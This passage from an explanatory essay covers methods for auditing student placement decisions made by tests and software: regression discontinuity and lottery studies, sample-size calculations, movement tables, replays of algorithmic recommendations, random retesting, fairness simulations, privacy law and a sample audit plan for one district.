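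Studies of Reading Recovery show why the later years matter. *Replication of Large Scale RCT Results with Regression Discontinuity* (May, Jones Sarfo and Englert, 2018), a study run parallel to the trial, compared children on either side of the programme's entry score. It found first-grade gains of 0.65 to 0.84 standard deviations, close to the trial's result. *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade* (May, Blakeney and colleagues, 2023) found that, on state tests two and three years later, children who had received the lessons scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations lower than similar children who had not.

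That reversal rests on incomplete data. Sparks (2022), in *Concerns Raised Over Reading Recovery's Long-Term Effects*, reports that the researchers could trace fewer than a quarter of the children to third grade and only 15% to fourth. The programme's own organisation, in the Reading Recovery Council of North America's *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*, makes the same complaint and says the two groups were never equivalent, since the weakest readers got the lessons. The missing scores are a serious weakness, although the researchers found no sign that the missing children differed between the two groups. The complaint about equivalence is weaker, because the method allows for differences between the groups and compares them only at the cut-off. Sparks also reports May's suggestion that schools may have withdrawn other help from children who had improved,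 in which case the later loss would have come partly from what the schools did next.

Another study followed a placement into adult life. In the early 2000s, Texas required third-graders who failed a reading test three times to repeat the year unless their parents obtained an exemption. Chalkbeat's *Holding kids back in 3rd grade can raise test scores* (2026) reports that the economist Jiee Zhong compared children who barely failed with children who barely passed. The repeaters had much higher scores at the end of fourth grade, but the advantage faded. They were 9 percentage points less likely to graduate from high school, and at 26 they earned about $3,500 (19%) less a year. An audit that ended at fourth grade would have found only the higher scores.

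The choice of comparison can also change the answer. *The Effects of Test-based Retention on Student Outcomes over Time* (Schwerdt, West and Winters, 2015) found that the gains of Florida children who repeated a grade disappeared when they were compared with children of the same age, but remained when they were compared with children in the same grade, who were a year younger. Both comparisons are valid, since one measures what children know at fifteen and the other what they know on reaching tenth grade.

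Some harm appears only in later outcomes, such as earnings. *Long-Term Effects of Grade Retention* (ter Meulen, 2023) compared Dutch students who narrowly failed their final school exam with those who narrowly passed. Both groups got the same qualifications in the end, but those who had to repeat the year earned 8.5% less at age 28 because they had started work later.

A regression discontinuity study goes wrong if someone can move scores above the cut-off. If teachers re-mark the papers of children they think deserve to pass, the children just above the cut-off will differ from those just below it in ways the score does not show. The usual warning sign is a pile-up of scores at 75 and a shortage at 74. The study also goes wrong if something else changes at the same score, such as school funding. Even when it works, it describes only people near the cut-off, so it misses children whom a biased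 test badly misjudged.

### How many students an audit needs

Moving down to a remedial course lowered completion of the college course by about 5 points in the New York trial. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall of that size, from 45% to 40%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size and a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of students in each group is:

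(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many students.

The two groups together need about 3,060 students, all of them near the cut-off. A district with 20,000 students has roughly 1,500 in each grade. If a tenth of its ninth-graders are near the cut-off, it gains 150 usable students a year and would need about twenty years to reach that total. After five years it would have 750, enough to detect a fall of about 10 points but not one of 5. To detect a 5-point fall within a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the students, the audit needs ten times the total, about 30,600.

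Regression discontinuity needs more students than a lottery because score and placement are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Owen and Varian calculated how much a partial lottery helps, assuming that scores are spread evenly, half the students are on each side of the cut-off, and the outcome follows a straight line on each side. If a share Δ of students enter the lottery, the study is 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²) times as efficient as one with no lottery. For the same 5-point fall, the formula gives roughly these numbers.

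| Share of students in the lottery | Students needed |
|---|---|
| None (regression discontinuity) | 12,200 |
| 20% | 9,900 |
| 50% | 5,300 |
| Everyone | 3,060 |

The first row understates the sample needed in practice. Researchers usually discard students far from the cut-off, because a straight line may not fit them. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* re-examined four published studies and found that this raises the required sample to between 9 and 17 times that of a randomised trial, or 27,500 to 52,000 students here. Loose enforcement of the cut-off raises it further. In an example from the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a trial needs 264 people, but a regression discontinuity design needs 6,568 when crossing the cut-off changes the treatment of only 60% of them.

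Showing that a gap grew takes more data than showing that it exists. If a gap widened from 5 points to 8, the auditor has to detect a change of only 3 points. That would take a lottery of about 8,500 students if each student's early and late results correlate at 0.5, and more if the correlation is weaker.

Good records can reduce the number of students an audit needs. Suppose a new method changes 26% of placements, as the algorithm did in mathematics in the college trial, and each change lowers the student's outcome by 5 points. The average gap across all students would be 1.3 points, and detecting it would take about 45,000 students. If the log shows each student's placement under both methods, the auditor can compare only the students whose placement depended on the method, and the audit needs about 11,800 students in total.

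Most districts would therefore have to pool their data. Figlio and Özek (2019), in *An Extra Year to Learn English?*, combined data from 12 Florida districts to study children learning English who repeated third grade. *The Uncertain Role of Educational Software in Remediating Student Learning* (2021) combined data from three education agencies and used the logs of an online mathematics program to compare students on either side of the score that decided which version they received. Pooled studies should compare students within each district and then average the results, since a score of 74 may mean different things in different districts.

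Deke, Wei and Kautz (2021) point out in *Asymdystopia* that as studies grow large enough to detect small effects, small biases produce more false conclusions. A false gap of 1 point caused by uneven departures is tolerable in a study looking for a 5-point fall, but not in one looking for a 1.3-point fall.

### Counting who moves

A movement table is much easier to produce, since it needs only the enrolment records that every school keeps. It shows the share of people who leave a track each year, and the auditor should break this down by group and entry score. In this invented example, 600 pupils enter a support class whose cut-off score is 75.

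| Score at entry | Entered | Left for a regular class in year 1 | Left in year 2 | Left in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–74 | 200 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 28 of 140 (20%) | 11 of 112 (10%) |
| 60–69 | 300 | 36 of 300 (12%) | 26 of 264 (10%) | 19 of 238 (8%) |
| Below 60 | 100 | 4 of 100 (4%) | 4 of 96 (4%) | 4 of 92 (4%) |

Pupils who only just qualified leave most often, as they should, because false placements are concentrated among them. If all three rows showed 4%, the school would probably not be reconsidering anyone's placement. The drop from 30% to 10% in the top row doesn't prove that the class holds pupils back, since pupils with temporary difficulties leave first.

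The breakdown by group is often more revealing. If, in the top row, 40% of one group and 20% of another leave in the first year despite similar entry scores, either the second group is learning less in the class or the school is slower to notice its progress. The table can't show which. It can also make a school look better than it is if departures to other districts, dropping out and moves to a lower track all count as "left", so each destination needs its own column.

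### Does an old label still matter?

To find out whether the school is slow to notice progress, an auditor can give a new test to a random sample of students, using assessors who don't know the students' histories. Among students with the same new score, the auditor then compares the current placements of students who once had the label and students who never did. If 60% of the formerly labelled students who score 50 are in the lower track, but only 30% of the others who score 50 are, the old label may still be affecting placement decisions. This is a practical test for what Heckman called true state dependence.

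Differences in true ability that the test doesn't capture can produce the same result. Suppose the formerly labelled students have an average true ability of 40 and the others 60, and the new test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Under classical test theory, students who score 50 have an expected true ability of 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48 if they once had the label and 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52 if they did not. Among students with that score, a school that ignored the label and judged true ability perfectly would still place more of the formerly labelled ones in the lower track.

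A second independent test helps separate the explanations. Averaging two such tests raises reliability to about 0.89 and shrinks the hidden difference from 4 points to about 2. If the placement gap shrinks too, measurement error explains much of it. If the gap barely changes, the more likely cause is the label or some difference that neither test measures. Comparing only students who were originally just above or below the cut-off is better still, because chance largely decided which of them got the label.

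The test can also miss harm, because a child who learned less in the first placement now has a lower score. An audit could find that old labels have no influence on today's decisions when all the harm from those labels happened years ago in the classroom.

### Replaying the decisions without the label

When software does the sorting, an auditor can also test the earlier label's influence directly. The auditor first reruns the same version of the model on saved student files to check that it reproduces the original recommendations, then removes the earlier label, runs the model again and counts how many recommendations change. This requires a log of the exact inputs and the model version.

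Suppose a district replays 2,000 files. With nothing changed, 3% get a different recommendation because the software is partly random. With the label removed, 9% do. The label therefore accounts for changes in roughly 6% of the files, or about 120 students. If removing it moves 100 of them up and 20 down, the label mostly pushes students into lower tracks. But a replay does not show which recommendation was right, so the auditor would need to retest the 120 students or check how similar students later did.

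A small count of changed recommendations can understate the label's influence, because the courses and marks that followed from a wrong label stay in the student's file after the label is removed. The auditor can run a second replay that also removes those courses and marks, but this would probably change too many recommendations, since marks also reflect what a student can do. The label's full influence probably lies between the two counts.

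*Data Patching* (2026) notes that audit findings may no longer apply once someone updates or reconfigures a system. If the vendor retrains its model every year, the district needs a new replay every year.

### Retesting people at random

Scheduled random retests both detect and fix errors, while the methods described so far only detect them. Each year the district randomly selects students from every track, including the regular classes. Independent assessors retest those students without knowing their placement, and the school acts on the results.

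Audits can retest children in random order, but every child should be retested by a set deadline. If a district retests a random 10% each year and does no other retesting, a child has a 28% chance of going twelve years without a test. At the rate New York was testing in Daniel Hoffman's time, about 500 of 13,500 pupils a year, the chance would have been about 64%. If a district randomly assigned each child to be retested in one of the next three years, no child would wait longer than three years.

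Plotting the share of misplaced pupils by years spent in the track shows whether ordinary reviews are working. If assessors find that 20% of pupils in their first year in a support class do not belong there, but only 5% of those in their fourth year, the school is finding its mistakes. If the fourth-year figure is still 20%, it probably isn't. A rising figure is harder to interpret, because it may include children the class has helped so much that they no longer need it.

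A random retesting schedule is also an experiment. Comparing the later results of children randomly assigned to be retested in the first year with those of children assigned to the third measures the harm of two more years of uncorrected placement. The difference will be small, though. If retesting moves only 15% of children and each of them gains 5 points, the average gain across all children is 0.75 points, which takes about 136,000 children to detect.

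Retests mislead when they share the original test's bias, as a second spoken test would have done for Hoffman. They also introduce new errors, so a school should confirm a result with a second test before removing a child's support. The best evidence that a small amount of exploration can break a loop still comes from a simulation, in which a tutor offered some students harder questions than its estimates called for. No one has tried that rule on real students.

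### Simulating what nobody has followed

A district choosing software has no later outcomes to study. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty using loans. Past records come from a single approval rule, so they do not show how people would respond to another one, and testing a rule that the researcher expects to harm people would be unethical. A simulation replaces people with equations for how they respond.

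D'Amour and colleagues (2020) argued for this approach with a lending example, which Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym*, an account of the software that Google released for such studies. A lender can approve equal shares of the creditworthy applicants in two groups every year and still approve unequal shares over the whole period. The same can happen at a college. Suppose it admits 50% of the capable applicants from each group in the first year and 10% in the second. If group A has 80 capable applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, and group B has 20 and then 80, the college admits 42 of A's 100 capable applicants and 18 of B's 100, although each annual audit would find equal treatment.

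Palit and colleagues also accounted for people applying less often when their group is repeatedly rejected. When they trained a lending model to approve equally creditworthy people at equal rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When they trained it to narrow the gap in wealth instead, nearly everyone received a loan, and the lender kept about two-thirds of its maximum profit. In schools, the equivalent would be students who stop asking for advanced courses and so no longer appear in the data on refusals.

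*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for use when assumptions are uncertain. The developer lists the settings of the system, such as its cut-off, and the unknown features of the world, such as how much a rejection harms someone. The program simulates many random futures for each combination, then ranks the settings and features by how strongly they affect unfairness over time. She, Biswas and colleagues argue that the model of the world need not be accurate, because the aim is to learn which settings and features to watch. A district might find, for example, that the harm depends mostly on how often it retests students and very little on which of two models it buys.

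A gap between two groups in a single year could be random and temporary, or it could be lasting. In the simulations in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal chances drifted apart at random and then came back together, but a very small advantage for one group was enough to separate them permanently.

None of this is evidence that a particular system has harmed anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) criticises the field for relying on ad hoc models whose assumptions are hard to compare. A model's results can depend heavily on a single assumption, as the tutoring simulation's did.

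### Who may run these audits, and with what records

A lottery is easiest to defend when there are more applicants than places. Otherwise, as Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2017) note, creating a control group means leaving places empty while eligible people go without. A lottery is also defensible when nobody knows which track would serve a student better, which is often true within a few points of a cut-off. It is not defensible for services the student has a right to. Under IDEA, for example, a school cannot use a lottery to decide which eligible children get special education. The New York colleges told students about the research and let them opt out, and districts should do at least as much with parents. Given the results of the New York trial, it would be hard to justify a new lottery that sends students who passed the old test to a traditional remedial course.

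Following people for years requires records that most schools do not hold. Zhong's *Online Appendix for "Early Grade Retention Harms Adult Earnings"* describes how Texas links school, college and wage files through a substitute for each person's Social Security number. Students' recorded gender agreed in about 99% of the matches checked. The wage files leave out the self-employed and anyone working in another state, and Zhong counted people with no record as earning nothing. She reasons that few people move, citing a rate of 1.8% in one year, but that could add up to more than a tenth of a class over the eight years after high school. If children who narrowly passed the reading test were more likely to leave Texas for better jobs, the study would understate the harm of repeating the year.

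American privacy law allows such links with restrictions. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a school shares records that identify a child. It makes exceptions for research done on the school's behalf to improve teaching and for official evaluations of public programmes. Outside researchers need a written agreement and must destroy the data when they no longer need it, so the agreement for a five-year audit should cover all five years from the start. IDEA also lets parents ask a school to destroy special education records that it no longer needs, which protects children from old labels but can remove the evidence that a label was wrong.

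Few outsiders can force a vendor to open its system, as Nevada's school funding commission found. Parents can inspect their own child's records, which may show a score but not how other children fared. State auditors can examine public agencies, as New York's comptroller did, and a court can order disclosure during a lawsuit. In the European Union, regulators will be able to demand the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes that most AI audits are internal, so the public rarely hears about them. A district has the most power before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy unless the vendor agrees to keep old model versions, give notice of updates and allow replays.

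### A plan for one school district

The district of 20,000 students discussed earlier has used a test score to recommend which ninth-graders should take a support class before algebra, and is now buying software to do this. Each year it holds a lottery for the 150 or so students nearest the cut-off. Students who opt out follow the software's recommendation, subject to a teacher's review.

| When | What the district does | What stops the system |
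|---|---|---|
| Day one | Logs every input, the model version, the score, the cut-off, the recommendation, the placement the old test would have given, the lottery result, the final decision and who made it. Blindly retests a sample placed by the old method. | The vendor cannot reproduce past recommendations from the log. |
| After one year | Replays the files without old labels. Blindly retests random samples from both classes. Starts the movement table. | The retests find clearly more misplaced students than under the old method, or the vendor has changed the model without notice. |
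| After three years | Compares algebra completion in the two lottery groups. Runs the past-label test. | Completion is at least 5 points lower in the group sent to the support class. |
| After five years | Compares graduation rates, plots the gap for every term and pools the results with other districts. | The gap has not closed, or the pooled results show no benefit from the support class. |

The three-year rule does not require statistical significance. After three years, two entering classes, or 300 lottery students, will have had two years to finish algebra. The rule would trigger by chance about 19% of the time if the support class made no difference, about half the time if the class lowered completion by 5 points, and about 81% of the time if it lowered completion by 10 points. Waiting for a significant result would produce fewer false alarms but would leave students in a harmful class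 for years longer. The looser rule is the better choice because, after a false alarm, the district only has to return to its old method while it investigates.

If the district stops using the software, it should use its log to find every student whom the software put in the support class but the old test would not have. It should offer these students a new assessment and give those who missed algebra a way to take it before they graduate.
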